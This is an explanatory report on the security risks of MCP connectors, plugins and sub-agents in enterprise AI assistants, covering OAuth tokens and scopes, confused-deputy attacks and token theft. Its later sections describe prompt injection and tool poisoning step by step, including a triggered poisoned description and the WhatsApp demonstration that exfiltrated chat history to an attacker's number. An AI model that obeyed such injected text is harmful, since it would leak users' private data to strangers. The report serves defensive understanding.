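# Model Context Protocol connections, plugins and sub-agents in enterprise AI assistants: what they add to an organisation's risk

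## What connectors, skills, commands and sub-agents add to an assistant

An enterprise AI assistant is a large language model that an organisation offers its staff inside an application such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Microsoft Copilot. The model only takes in and produces text, so software around it carries out actions such as opening a customer record or sending an email. An extension is anything added to an assistant that widens what it can read, do or be told to do. Extensions come as connectors, skills, commands, hooks and sub-agents, and a plugin is a package that installs several of them together. The access that makes an extension useful also allows errors and attackers to do harm.

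Connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI applications discover and call outside tools and data sources. The AI company Anthropic released it on 25 November 2024. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) says the standard was needed because every new data source required "its own custom implementation". Without a shared protocol, a company with five assistants and twenty internal systems could need a hundred separate integrations. With one, it needs twenty-five, one for each assistant and one for each system.

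In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. In *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation*, Soria Parra (2025), one of the protocol's inventors, counted 10,000 active servers at the time and listed ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Claude among the applications that support it. The connectors of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic therefore work on the same principle, and one customer-database server can serve all four. The protocol has no format for hooks or sub-agents, so each vendor defines its own. Anthropic published its skill format as a separate open standard, also in December 2025.

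Use has grown steeply since, though the published figures measure different things. Programmers build MCP software with development kits (SDKs), and in December 2025 Anthropic put downloads of the Python and TypeScript kits at more than 97 million a month. In July 2026 the protocol's maintainers gave a figure close to half a billion, but for kits in four languages (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Downloads overstate the number of users because automated build systems fetch the same kit repeatedly, so calls are a better measure. *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reports that ChatGPT users' MCP calls reached 98 times their January level by August, after more than doubling in a single month. The foundation gave no absolute number, so the January level may have been low.

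### From producing text to reading and acting

Without extensions, an assistant can only advise. In *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, Granados (2026) describes a model that suggests a list of steps and a user who then opens the calendar, finds the document and updates the customer record by hand. Granados considers this a drawback, since the model works from incomplete information and the user spends time on coordination. It is also a safeguard, because a person has to carry out every action in the company's systems, and the model has no information about the company beyond its training and what someone types or pastes.

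A connector is a configured link between the assistant and one MCP server, the program that offers tools and data. It usually has a user's sign-in attached. A tool is a function the model can call, such as "find an account" or "send a message", with a description in ordinary language. Through a connector, the assistant can read material that nobody pasted in and, if the server offers tools that write, make changes.

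Skills and commands add to the assistant's instructions. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the assistant loads when a task seems to call for it. Anthropic's *Plugins overview* gives the example of a "brand voice" skill that activates when someone drafts an external message. A command is a stored workflow that the user starts by name, so the user knows when it runs, whereas a skill can load without anyone asking for it.

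A hook is code that runs automatically when a set event occurs, such as a tool call or an edit to a file. The host, which is the application that runs the model and carries out its tool calls, also runs the hooks. Anthropic recommends hooks for things that should happen every time without asking. The model does not decide whether a hook runs, which makes hooks suitable for compliance checks but means that a malicious script placed in one would also run automatically.

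The main agent, the model instance that talks to the user, can hand a task to a sub-agent, a second instance that does the work and returns a result. The sub-agent has its own list of tools and its own context, which is all the text available to a model when it produces its next step. A research task may involve fifty web pages, and using a sub-agent keeps them out of the main conversation. Several sub-agents can also run in parallel.

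Anthropic tells users that a plugin's skills and commands are instructions for the model, while its hooks and sub-agents can run commands on the user's computer. Hooks and sub-agents generally don't run in ordinary Claude chat, but they do run in Cowork, Anthropic's workspace for longer office tasks, and in Claude Code, its programming tool. An administrator who tests a plugin only in chat before allowing it in Cowork has therefore generally not tested its hooks and sub-agents.

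### One tool call, step by step

MCP divides the work between a host, its clients and the servers. The host creates one client for each server, and a client is the part of the host that exchanges messages with that server. A call then runs as follows.

1. The client sends the server a request named `tools/list`. The server returns its tools, each with a name, a description and a schema that sets out which inputs the tool accepts. The server may leave out tools that the user's permissions do not cover.
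2. The host places the descriptions, or a selection of them, in the model's context. Whoever built the server wrote those descriptions, and the model uses them to decide which tool fits the task.
3. The model produces a proposal: the name of a tool and the values to fill in. This is still only text. The model has no connection of its own to the server.
4. The host decides whether the proposal may go ahead, perhaps after showing it to the user, and the client sends it to the server as a `tools/call` request.
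5. The server does the work and returns a result, which can be text, an image, structured data or an error message. If the server needs something more, such as a confirmation, it returns a question, and the client repeats the call with the user's answer attached.
6. The host adds the result to the context, and the model produces its next step, which may be an answer to the user or another call.

The loop can run many times for one request. In an example from the Agentic AI Foundation, a user asks for help preparing for a meeting, and the assistant may check a calendar, search Slack messages and emails, and then read documents from Google Drive.

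Step 4 is where a person can intervene, and the protocol leaves it largely to the host. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that governs these calls, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and invoke them on its own. It recommends but does not require that a human always be able to deny a call, and the protocol does not prescribe a particular screen or prompt. Two hosts that comply with the standard can therefore differ completely in what they show users before an email is sent.

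Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers; the full history stays with the host. A mailbox server thus has no direct view of the customer database. But the results from both end up in the same context, and the model can write anything it has read from one into a call to the other.

### The request format and the end of sessions

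The current version of the protocol is named after its release date, 2026-07-28. The example below shows how a call in that version looks up a company in a customer database. It leaves out the sign-in token and the routine web headers.

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Mcp-Name: find_account
Mcp-Method: tools/call
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {
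   "name": "find_account",
   "arguments": {"company": "Harrow Freight"},
   "_meta": {
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}}}}
```

The lines at the top are headers, which network equipment can read without opening the message. The part in braces is the message itself. It contains the tool's name, the input, and a `_meta` block that lists the protocol version and the optional features the client supports, in this case none. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires both `_meta` fields on every request. A client may add its own name and version, but the protocol does not verify them, and the specification advises against using them for security decisions.

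Earlier versions spread this information over several messages. The client first sent an `initialize` request, the server replied with a session number, and every later request carried that number. This caused trouble for large services, which use a load balancer to spread requests among many copies of the same server. According to Model Context Protocol, the session tied a client to the copy that had issued the number. Operators had to route each client back to its own copy or give all the copies a shared store of session data. The new format is stateless, which means each request contains everything the server needs to process it, so any copy can take it.

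Some tasks still need memory between calls. For these, a server can return an identifier, such as one for a saved list of prospects, and the model passes it back as an ordinary input on the next call. The identifier is then in the context, where the model can reuse it or pass it to another tool. For servers with sign-in, the specification treats such an identifier as a name, not proof of permission, and advises the server to check the caller's rights on every call.

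The headers also matter to security teams, who can place a gateway between hosts and servers to check, block and record calls. The gateway can identify a call to `find_account` from two header lines, without parsing the message. Servers must reject any request whose headers don't match its message, because otherwise a caller could name one tool in the headers and run another.

### Local and remote servers

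The request above goes to a remote server, which runs on a provider's machines and is reached by the client over the web. A local server runs on the user's computer. The client starts it as a subprocess (Model Context Protocol, 2025) and exchanges messages with it without using a network.

A local server in a plugin runs "with the same permissions as any other program you run", according to Anthropic's *Use plugins in Claude*. A remote server receives what the host sends it and can access whatever the connected account opens to it. Unless something confines it, a local server can also read files unrelated to its task. Hugging Face's *MCP Key Concepts and Architecture* compares the security of the two, listing "no exposure" for local servers and a need for authentication for remote ones. This is correct about network exposure but omits a local server's access to the machine it runs on.

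### A sales plugin, before and after

Take an invented company that installs a sales plugin for its account managers in Cowork. The plugin has five parts, close to the ones in Anthropic's own examples:

- a connector to the customer database, with tools to find accounts, read notes and update deals
- a connector to the user's mailbox, with tools to search, read and send
- a web-research sub-agent, which can search the web and open pages
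- a brand-voice skill with the company's rules for writing to customers
- the command `/prospect-research`, which sets out how to prepare for a first approach

An account manager types the command and the name of a prospect, Harrow Freight. The main agent looks up the company in the customer database, gets recent news from the sub-agent and searches the mailbox for earlier correspondence. It then loads the brand-voice skill and drafts an introductory email. Doing this by hand might take most of an hour.

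Anthropic states that installing a plugin in Cowork does not add any connector or sign the user in to one. Those are separate steps. On Anthropic's business plans, an owner of the organisation's account first adds the connectors, and each employee then connects their own account.

| | Before installation | Plugin installed, connectors not yet connected | Connectors connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can read | The conversation and whatever the user pastes | Also public web pages | Also the customer records and mail that the user's account can open |
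| What it can do | Produce text | Also search the web and open pages | Also update deals and send mail from the user's address |
| What instructions it receives | Those of the user, the employer and the vendor | Also those of the plugin's author | Also the tool descriptions of the two servers' authors |
| Whose text can reach it | Only what the user chooses to paste | Also that of anyone who publishes a web page | Also that of anyone who emails the user or writes in the customer database |

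A plugin can affect an assistant even when nobody is using it. According to Anthropic's *Plugins overview* for Claude Code, an enabled plugin is part of every session. The names and descriptions of the skills, sub-agents and commands that the model can invoke on its own stay in the context on every turn. The plugin's local servers run alongside the session, and its hooks run when their trigger events occur. Everything the plugin runs has the user's own rights.

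The last row of the table is the source of prompt injection, a problem that text-only assistants hardly have. Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user or operator. The host can label an email as a tool result, but the label does not guarantee that the model will treat the email only as information. After installation, a stranger can put text in front of the model by sending an email and waiting for a search to retrieve it, whereas previously they had to persuade the account manager to paste it.

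The standard protection against excess access is least privilege, the long-standing rule that a component gets only the access its task needs. The web-research sub-agent needs to open web pages but not the mailbox, so its tool list should not include the mailbox. The customer-database connector is harder to restrict because the command `/prospect-research` only reads records, while other tasks in the same plugin update them. If the connector has one set of permissions for everything, the command can change deals although it never needs to. The company could split the connector in two, but that would mean more administration and a second sign-in for each employee.

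### Risk surface, and what "adds" means

A risk surface is the set of points where an error or an attacker could cause harm, together with the harm reachable from each. An inventory of a company's extensions counts the points but doesn't measure the harm. Ten connectors to public reference works may add less risk than one connector to payroll.

The brand-voice skill shows why both points of entry and reachable harm matter. It opens no data and performs no action, but it is a point of entry because anyone who can edit the file can change the instructions behind every customer email the assistant drafts. While the assistant can only produce text, the worst result is a bad draft that a person may or may not send. Once the mailbox connector is live, the same file can influence an assistant that reads and sends mail, so the harm reachable through the skill grows even though nobody has changed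 it.

Whether an extension adds risk depends on what it is compared with, because the work already existed and carried risks before the extension was introduced. Two comparisons are useful, and they give different answers.

One comparison is with an employee who does the same work by hand. The account manager could already read the customer database and send mail to anyone, so the plugin doesn't give her access to any new records. She could also attach the wrong file or fall for a fraudulent email when working by hand. But she would see each record before using it and each message before sending it, and the plugin removes that review between steps. The assistant may read forty emails and make ten tool calls before she looks at anything, and a mistake in the third call carries into the seven that follow.

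The other comparison is with a purpose-built integration, a program that a developer writes to connect two particular systems, for example to copy new contacts from the mailbox into the customer database every night. Such a program also runs unattended, holds stored credentials and may have flaws, so a stolen credential or a server bug is not a new kind of risk in a connector. The difference is that the developer fixed the integration's sequence of actions in advance, whereas an assistant chooses its next call based on the text in its context. If an email contains the words "forward this customer's file", the integration only copies them, but they can influence which call the assistant makes next.

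The number of connections also matters. A purpose-built integration takes a developer's time, which limits how many a company will commission and means somebody has at least thought about each one. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that Claude's directory alone listed more than 950 MCP servers by July 2026. A single connector may carry little more risk than the integration it replaces, but a company can now connect many systems that it would never have paid a developer to integrate.

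## Whose authority a tool call uses

The model has no account in the customer database. When the assistant looks up Harrow Freight there, the call succeeds because the client attaches a credential, usually one that the account manager obtained by signing in, and the database treats the call as hers. How much harm a bad call can do depends largely on what that credential gives access to.

### Authority, capability and intent

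Authority is permission from someone entitled to give it, and a system checks for it before carrying out a call. Capability is what a tool is able to do, and intent is what the user asked for.

In the sales plugin, the tool for updating deals can change any deal in the database. The account manager covers the northern region, so the database lets her change only northern deals. This morning she asked for a briefing on Harrow Freight, which requires no changes. If the model proposes an update to a southern deal, the database rejects it because she lacks the authority. But the database would carry out an update to a northern deal, even though she never asked for one.

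The database could not have known. Because the conversation stays with the host, the server can't compare a call with the request behind it.

### OAuth, from consent to refresh

For remote servers, MCP's sign-in rules are based on OAuth, a web standard for giving an application limited access to an account without giving it the password. OAuth has four roles. The account manager is the resource owner, the person whose access is being used. The MCP client inside the host is the OAuth client, and the MCP server is the resource server, which holds the data. An authorization server signs her in and issues tokens. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) mainly warns against treating the client as the owner, since the token it carries represents authority delegated by the owner.

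Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the sequence, which runs like this for the customer database:

1. The client calls the server without a token. The server refuses and points the client to a document that names its authorization server.
2. The client opens the authorization server's page in the account manager's browser. The request states what access the client wants and for which MCP server.
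3. She signs in and approves the request. This approval is her consent.
4. The browser returns a one-time code to the client, which exchanges it for an access token. The client must also present a secret that it created at the start, so a stolen code is useless on its own.
5. The client attaches the token to every later call, and the server checks it each time.

An access token is a string that represents the user's approval. MCP uses bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. A token's scope is the set of actions and data it permits, such as `deals:read`. Its audience is the server that may accept it, and its expiry is the time after which that server must reject it. The authorization server may also issue a refresh token, which the client exchanges for new access tokens so that the user does not have to sign in again at every expiry. A short expiry therefore limits how long a thief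 can use a copied access token, but it helps much less if the thief also takes the refresh token.

The server should apply the user's own permissions as well as the token's scopes. A token with `deals:read` should still show the account manager only northern deals. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists relying on a token's scopes alone as a common mistake.

When a server refuses a client's first call, it can list the scopes the client needs. If it doesn't, the client requests every scope the server publishes, because a general-purpose assistant usually can't judge which ones a particular database requires. If the operator has published every scope, the client will ask for full access from the start. The guidance therefore asks operators to publish only a minimal set.

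A client that starts with little can ask for more later. If the account manager updates a deal with a read-only token, the server's refusal looks roughly like this:

```
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
                         scope="deals:write"
```

The client then requests a new token that covers the old scopes and the new one. The specification calls this step-up authorization. This process only adds scopes, so a connector that needed `deals:write` once in March may still have it in October unless somebody revokes it.

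### An earlier consent, reused for another client

A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. The programmer Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988 with the example of a compiler that could write to a billing file. When a user named that file as the destination for the compiler's output, the compiler overwrote the bills.

In MCP, one form of the problem arises with proxies. An MCP proxy is a server that relays calls to another company's service. Suppose the vendor of the customer database offers no MCP server, so the sales company uses a proxy from a third firm. The vendor knows this proxy as a single application with one ID, however many assistants connect through it. *Security Best Practices* describes how an attacker can exploit that:

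1. The account manager connects her assistant through the proxy and approves the access on the vendor's consent page.
2. The vendor's site stores a cookie in her browser, which records that she has approved the proxy.
3. An attacker registers a client of their own with the proxy, which accepts new clients automatically. As the return address for authorization codes, the attacker gives a machine they control.
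4. The attacker sends her a link that starts a sign-in for this new client.
5. She clicks on it. The vendor's site finds the cookie, matches it to the proxy's ID and skips the consent page.
6. The proxy sends an authorization code to the attacker's machine. The attacker exchanges it for a token and can now use the database as her.

She had consented to the proxy on behalf of her own assistant, and the proxy applied that consent to a stranger's client. The attack requires the shared ID, the automatic registration, the remembered consent and a proxy with no consent page of its own. MCP makes the proxy's builder responsible for providing that page. Before it forwards a user to the vendor, the proxy must get the user's consent for each client separately, on a page that names the client and the address where the tokens will be sent. This works because the proxy can tell the two clients apart.

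### A valid token, steered by someone else's text

The other form works through text the model reads, so the attacker needs no stolen code. The account manager runs `/prospect-research`, and the mailbox search returns forty emails. One, from a stranger, contains text that the model follows as an instruction to collect other customers' contract terms. The model proposes a call to the customer database, and the client attaches her token. The server confirms that the token is genuine, current, meant for this server and sufficient for reading notes, then returns the notes. All of these checks worked correctly, but the call followed the instruction of a stranger who has no account in the database.

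A consent page for each client would not have helped, because the call came from the right client. The guide *MCP Security Best Practices* classes both forms as "confused deputy" problems. It makes server builders responsible for the proxy problem, which they can fix with separate consent and exact address checks. For the injected instruction, it makes server builders and client operators jointly responsible and recommends least-privilege scopes and human approval. Narrow scopes limit what a misdirected call can reach, and approval gives a person the chance to stop it, but the assistant can still mistake an injected instruction for the user's.

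The damage an attacker can do by tricking an MCP server also depends on whose credential the server uses. FlowHunt's *MCP Authentication and Authorization* gives the example of Alice, who may read only her own files, and an MCP server whose service account can read everyone's. An attacker who gets the server to use its own credentials can obtain files that Alice couldn't open herself. If every call had to use Alice's token, the attacker could obtain only her files.

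### Passing a token on to another service

MCP servers often call other services. The customer-database server might fetch a prospect's credit rating from an outside agency. The easiest way to build this would be to forward the account manager's token to the agency, but MCP forbids this practice, known as token passthrough.

Token passthrough breaks access checks because the credit agency can only accept the token by ignoring its audience, the service it was issued for. The agency would then also accept a token that a thief copied from the database, or one that a malicious server received from its own users. Dissanayaka considers this the default outcome wherever nobody ties tokens to an audience, since many services trust the same identity provider. Each service may also assume the other has validated the token. And if a client can use the token at the agency directly, it bypasses any rate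 limits or monitoring on the MCP server.

The audit trail also becomes less reliable. The agency's log may record a request under the account manager's identity without showing that the database server sent it. The database server may be unable to read a token that another service issued, in which case it can't tell one client from another. An investigator with both logs would have no reliable way to reconstruct the request's path.

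Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) instead requires the server to act as a client in its own right and use a separate token issued by the agency's authorization server. This keeps the two relationships distinct, but the server in the middle now stores credentials for other services, possibly for every customer it has.

### Stored tokens: the Salesloft Drift theft

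Drift, a website chat product from the sales-software company Salesloft, shows how much data a store of access tokens can expose. Companies connected Drift to Salesforce, a widely used customer database, to turn conversations with website visitors into sales records. Drift held an OAuth token for each connection. In August 2025 thieves obtained the tokens and used them for about ten days to export data from the customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's Threat Intelligence Group counted more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The thieves searched the exported records for passwords and cloud access keys, which could give them access to other systems.

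The attackers did not need a flaw in Salesforce or an employee's password. An audience check would not have stopped them, because the tokens they presented to Salesforce had been issued for Salesforce. Narrower scopes would have reduced what each token gave access to. Salesloft and Salesforce ended the access on 20 August by revoking the tokens.

The theft is evidence of the risk from stored credentials in any integration, though it did not involve MCP or a misled model. It applies to connectors because a provider that runs a remote MCP server for many companies may hold a similar collection of credentials. Each customer can limit the scope of its own tokens but has little influence over how well the provider guards them.

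### Three ways to give the sales plugin access

The sales company can choose which credential its customer-database connector uses. Suppose the database holds northern and southern accounts, along with credit limits that only the finance department may view.

| | Shared service account | The employee's full access | Token limited to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential | One account for everyone who uses the connector | Her own sign-in, with every scope on offer | Her own sign-in, with `accounts:read` only |
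| What the northern account manager can read | All accounts and credit limits | Northern accounts | Northern accounts |
| What her southern colleague can read | All accounts and credit limits | Southern accounts | Southern accounts |
| What her assistant can change | Any deal | Northern deals | Nothing |
| What a stranger's text can reach through her assistant | The whole database | Everything she can read or change | Northern accounts, to read |
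| Name in the database's log | The service account | Hers | Hers |

The shared account is the easiest to set up, but it bypasses the company's database permissions for individual users. An account manager who asks for a customer's credit limit will get it, even if those permissions would have blocked the request. The MCP server could filter results for each user, but its builder would have to reproduce the database's rules, and an error could expose any data the account can read. A shared account does no harm if it can open only data that all staff may read, such as a price list.

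Giving an assistant a user's full access doesn't let anyone read more than before, but it gives the assistant far more access than most tasks require. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, criticises the MCP server of the code-hosting service GitHub for this. Users give the server blanket permission to act for them, which can mean reading and writing in all their public and private repositories, when they could have granted access to particular ones.

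The limited token is the best of the three for `/prospect-research`, although it restricts reading less than writing. It still gives access to every northern account when the account manager asked about only one. The specification lets a server base the scopes it requires on a call's inputs, so in principle the database could require a separate permission for Harrow Freight. The account manager would then see a consent page for each new prospect.

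Step-up authorization also weakens the limit over time. Once she has updated one deal, the connector's token includes `deals:write`, and the next run of `/prospect-research` uses the same token. To keep the command read-only, the company needs two connectors or a host that keeps separate tokens for separate tasks.

### How MCP's authorization rules changed

The first version of MCP, from November 2024, left authentication and authorization out of the core specification, and Anthropic told developers that clients and servers could agree on their own methods. The major changes in the March 2025 revision included an authorization framework based on OAuth 2.1 (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

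The next revision, in June 2025, separated the servers that hold data from those that issue access tokens, so MCP servers no longer had to issue tokens or handle sign-in themselves (Parecki, 2025). Clients also had to name the intended server in each token request, to prevent malicious servers from obtaining access tokens, according to Model Context Protocol.

The November 2025 revision added the gradual requests for scope described above. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025), it also introduced a new way for clients to identify themselves, the client ID metadata document. The client's ID is a web address where the authorization server reads a description of the client. Under the older method, dynamic registration, any client could register itself and receive an ID, which is one of the conditions for the proxy attack. The 2026-07-28 revision deprecated dynamic registration,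 but servers may still offer it for compatibility. The new documents have a weakness with desktop programs, because they prove who controls a web domain but not which program on a computer is receiving the authorization code.

The 2026-07-28 revision also added the issuer check, which addresses mix-up attacks. An assistant with twenty connectors may deal with many authorization servers, and an attacker who runs one of them can try to get the client to send it a code that a legitimate server issued. The secret from step 4 of the sign-in doesn't prevent this, because the client sends it to the attacker along with the code. The client must therefore now record the expected authorization server before it opens the browser. When the response arrives, the client compares the `iss` value, which names the issuer, with that record and rejects any mismatch.

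Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires clients to check the name if it is present, but only recommends that authorization servers include it. If a server has announced that it sends the name, the client rejects any response without it. If the server has made no such announcement, the client accepts a response without the name, and the check gives no protection. The maintainers expect to make the name compulsory in a later version.

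A good deal else remains optional:

- Authorization as a whole. A remote server that lets anyone call its tools complies with the standard.
- OAuth for local servers. They should take their credentials from the settings of the computer they run on, often in the form of a long-lived key.
- Short-lived access tokens, which the specification recommends without setting a maximum.

The NSA's guidance goes further and says that the core specification doesn't require any management of tokens over their lifetime. This slightly overstates the case, because the current text requires authorization servers to replace refresh tokens regularly for clients that can't keep a secret, such as desktop programs. The guidance is right about access tokens, for which the issuer can choose any lifetime.

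Waxell's *MCP Server Authentication* cites a May 2026 measurement by Zhou and colleagues, who found 7,973 live remote servers, 40.55% of which exposed tools without authentication. Some of these presumably offer public information and don't need a sign-in, so the figure is not a count of insecure servers. But a company can't assume that a server checks who is calling just because it supports MCP.

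New rules also take time to reach software in use. Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (January 2026) described the June 2025 version as more widely implemented than its successor. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, suspects that servers from the protocol's first year still rely on assumptions that the specification has since dropped. A buyer therefore has to ask which version of the specification a server follows.

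### Enterprise-managed authorization

In ordinary MCP authorization, each employee approves each server. An account manager with eight connectors goes through eight sign-ins, may pick her personal account by mistake in one of them, and leaves eight grants for someone to revoke when she changes jobs. *Enable enterprise IdP policy controls during MCP OAuth flows* (Parecki, June 2025) proposed an alternative, which the protocol's maintainers declared stable a year later under the name Enterprise-Managed Authorization.

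The extension gives the decision to the company's identity provider, the service that already handles staff sign-ins. The account manager signs in to the assistant once with her work account. For each server, the client requests a signed statement of who she is from the identity provider. Before issuing it, the provider checks the company's policy, for example whether her group may use the customer database. The client then exchanges the statement for an access token at that server's authorization server. She never sees a consent page for each server.

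Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* states that revocation at the identity provider takes effect immediately across all clients. This is true for new tokens, but a server may continue to accept an access token it has already issued until that token expires. The actual delay therefore probably depends on token lifetimes, which the core specification does not set.

The extension is off by default and works only if the identity provider, the client and the server's authorization server all support it. At the stable release, the Model Context Protocol project listed Okta as the first identity provider, Claude and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code as clients, and seven servers, including Atlassian, Figma and Linear. A company with a different identity provider or an in-house server would have had to wait for support or build its own.

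The trade-off looks favourable for most companies. Employees lose a chance to refuse a connection, but few could judge a list of scopes anyway, and administrators can see and withdraw access in one place. The policy sets who may use which server and with what scopes, but it doesn't check why the assistant makes a particular call.

### The payroll report

A sales director, for example, might use the same plugin. She approves her team's commissions, so the personnel department emails her its payroll report every month. Her mailbox token covers that report like any other message. If an email from a stranger leads the model to search for the report and read it, the token permits the access, but it is unclear whether anyone authorised it.

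The rules of access control allow this, because she is entitled to read the report, she connected the mailbox, and she approved a scope that includes reading mail. A speaker at an event covered by the Agentic AI Foundation warned of this situation, in which the access control system "does not flag anything since the agent had the required permissions".

A call can be authorised even if the user didn't foresee it when she approved the connection; otherwise, almost nothing the assistant does would be authorised. Dissanayaka stresses that OAuth records consent once, while the assistant may act on it hundreds of calls later in ways the user never pictured. She didn't have the payroll report in mind, but she didn't picture most of the useful calls either, and the purpose of an assistant is to spare her from choosing each one.

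A better test is whether the call served a task the director had set. A search for old correspondence with Harrow Freight passes, even if she had not thought of it herself. The payroll search fails because it served the stranger's purpose, so the director did not authorise it even though the token permitted the access.

If the company searches its logs after an incident, it will find no refused requests and no users who exceeded their rights, and the director will appear to have opened the report herself. Up to this point, the report has reached only the session of someone who is allowed to see it. It leaves the company if a later call sends it out, which a separate permission for sending mail might prevent.

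OAuth can reduce the difference between what the assistant is permitted to do and what the user intends, but it can't eliminate it. The personnel department could keep payroll reports in a system the assistant can't open, but that would remove the problem only for that kind of data. *MCP Auth vs Tool-Call Authorization After the 2026-07-28 Spec*, published by Permit.io, which sells access-control software, argues for a separate policy check on every call. Such a check could enforce a rule that the assistant never opens mail from the personnel department during prospect research. But somebody has to write that rule in advance, and it would also block the director when she has a good reason to use that mail in prospect research.

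### Whether ordinary integrations have the same problem

Arguably, little of this is specific to AI assistants. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes the latest changes to the protocol as addressing long-standing OAuth concerns, namely finding the right authorization server, checking who issued a response and keeping credentials tied to their issuer. The Salesloft Drift theft and Hardy's compiler also support this view.

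The objection is weaker for scopes. The developer of a purpose-built integration can request exactly the permissions its fixed calls need. Nobody can list in advance exactly which permissions an assistant will need, so an assistant will tend to do the same task with a broader token.

A company can apply its existing practices for storing, expiring and revoking tokens to its connectors. But a model can be steered in a way that a program with fixed steps can't, so more people can influence how a connector uses its permissions. The company should therefore give a connector narrower scopes than it would accept for a fixed program doing the same job.

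## When text from a connected tool acts as an instruction

The payroll search in the sales director's mailbox passed every permission check because the failure came earlier, when the model treated a stranger's email as an instruction. Every connector brings in more text that the model could treat as an instruction, and some of it reaches the model before the user types anything.

### Why models confuse instructions with data

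Before each step, the host joins the vendor's and employer's instructions, the tool descriptions, the user's messages and the tool results into one sequence of text. Markers show where each part begins and where it came from. The model calculates its next words from the whole sequence, so any sentence in it can affect the outcome. No separate component picks out the sentences that count as instructions.

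Developers train models to give the employer's and the user's instructions priority over text from tools, an approach known as the instruction hierarchy. This makes a model less likely to follow instructions in an email it reads. But unlike a permission check, which gives the same result every time, the model may respond unpredictably to wording it hasn't seen before.

Databases had a similar problem, called SQL injection, in which an attacker typed a database command into a form field and the database ran it. Programmers largely solved it by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never runs the data. That solution doesn't work for language models, because to summarise an email, a model has to interpret all its sentences, including any commands.

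A rule against following any text from a tool would also block ordinary work. Suppose the account manager asks the assistant to answer Harrow Freight's latest email and send whatever documents they need. She wants the assistant to act on the requests in that email. If one request is for another customer's contract terms, the assistant has to judge whether her instruction covers it. The label "tool result" doesn't help, because it applies to the whole email.

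### Descriptions, results and effects on other tools

Tool poisoning is prompt injection placed in a tool's name, description or parameter notes. In April 2025, the programmer Simon Willison discussed an example in which a tool adds two numbers but has an extra text field. Its description includes an instruction for the model to read a private file and put the contents in that field. In Willison's version, the tool sends the file to an outside server and then returns the correct sum.

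A poisoned description can also have no effect until a trigger appears. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes one that instructs the model to forward the whole conversation once the user types a chosen phrase, such as "thank you". The trigger could also be a pattern that marks valuable data, such as an access key. An administrator who tests the connector without activating the trigger would see nothing unusual.

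Malicious text can also arrive in a tool's result. Even if the server is legitimate and its author honest, an attacker only has to get text into the data the server returns, for example by sending an email. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, as opposed to a direct attack, in which the user tries to override the model's instructions. Many also count tool poisoning as indirect prompt injection.

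A tool's description can also change how the model uses a different tool. Suppose the account manager adds a currency converter. The converter can't open her mailbox, but the model reads its description in the same context as the mail tool's, and that description can contain a rule about how to send mail. If the rule is malicious and the model follows it, the model will misuse the mail tool, which acts with her token. A reviewer who checked only the converter's permissions would miss this risk.

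| | Poisoned description | Injected result | Description that affects another tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can write the text | Whoever controls the server | Anyone who can add to the data it returns | Whoever controls the server |
| When the model reads it | On every turn while the tool is loaded | After a call returns it | On every turn while the tool is loaded |
| Whether the model must call the attacker's tool | Often | There is none | No |
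| Whether a reviewer can read it in advance | Yes, unless the server changes it later | No | Yes, unless the server changes it later |

### The WhatsApp demonstration

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) shows how a hostile server can misuse a trusted one. The researchers, who work for an AI security company, connected the code editor Cursor to two MCP servers. One was a trusted server that could read and send the user's WhatsApp messages. The other, which the researchers controlled, offered a tool that returned a random fact of the day. The attack ran as follows:

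1. The user installs the hostile server and approves its tool, which at this point has a harmless description.
2. When the server starts for the second time, it supplies a new description. The editor doesn't tell the user about the change.
3. The new description contains a rule about the WhatsApp server's sending tool. Messages should go to a number the attacker controls, with the user's earlier messages attached, and a made-up technical reason explains why.
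4. The user asks the assistant to send someone a short message. The model fills in the attacker's number and adds the chat history, which is already in its context from an earlier call.
5. The editor asks the user to confirm. The dialog shows a phone number without a name and a message that seems to consist of a greeting. The rest is out of sight to the right, and the editor hides the scrollbar.
6. The user approves, and the WhatsApp server sends the message.

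The model never called the hostile server's tool, so a log of tool calls would show only calls to the trusted WhatsApp server. WhatsApp's encryption didn't help because it protects a message on its way to the recipient, who here was the attacker. Isolating the hostile server from the rest of the computer wouldn't have helped either, because the attack relied only on the model reading the hostile tool's description. WhatsApp supplied both the private data and the way to send it out, whereas many leaks need a second connector for one of these.

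The researchers chose the setup for this demonstration, which required the user to install a hostile server. Two days later, Invariant Labs added an experiment without that requirement. The attacker sent the user a single WhatsApp message, which the assistant read when it listed the user's chats, and the model then leaked the user's contacts. The researchers found this version somewhat harder, because the text that had worked as a description failed as a message until they rewrote it to look like the end of one record in the list of chats.

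In the sales plugin, the currency converter could take the role of the fact-of-the-day tool, and the mailbox connector could take the role of WhatsApp. The account manager would probably notice a strange recipient if she read every address before sending, but she is less likely to notice one in the blind-copy field of the eighth email that morning.

### Poisoned descriptions on real servers

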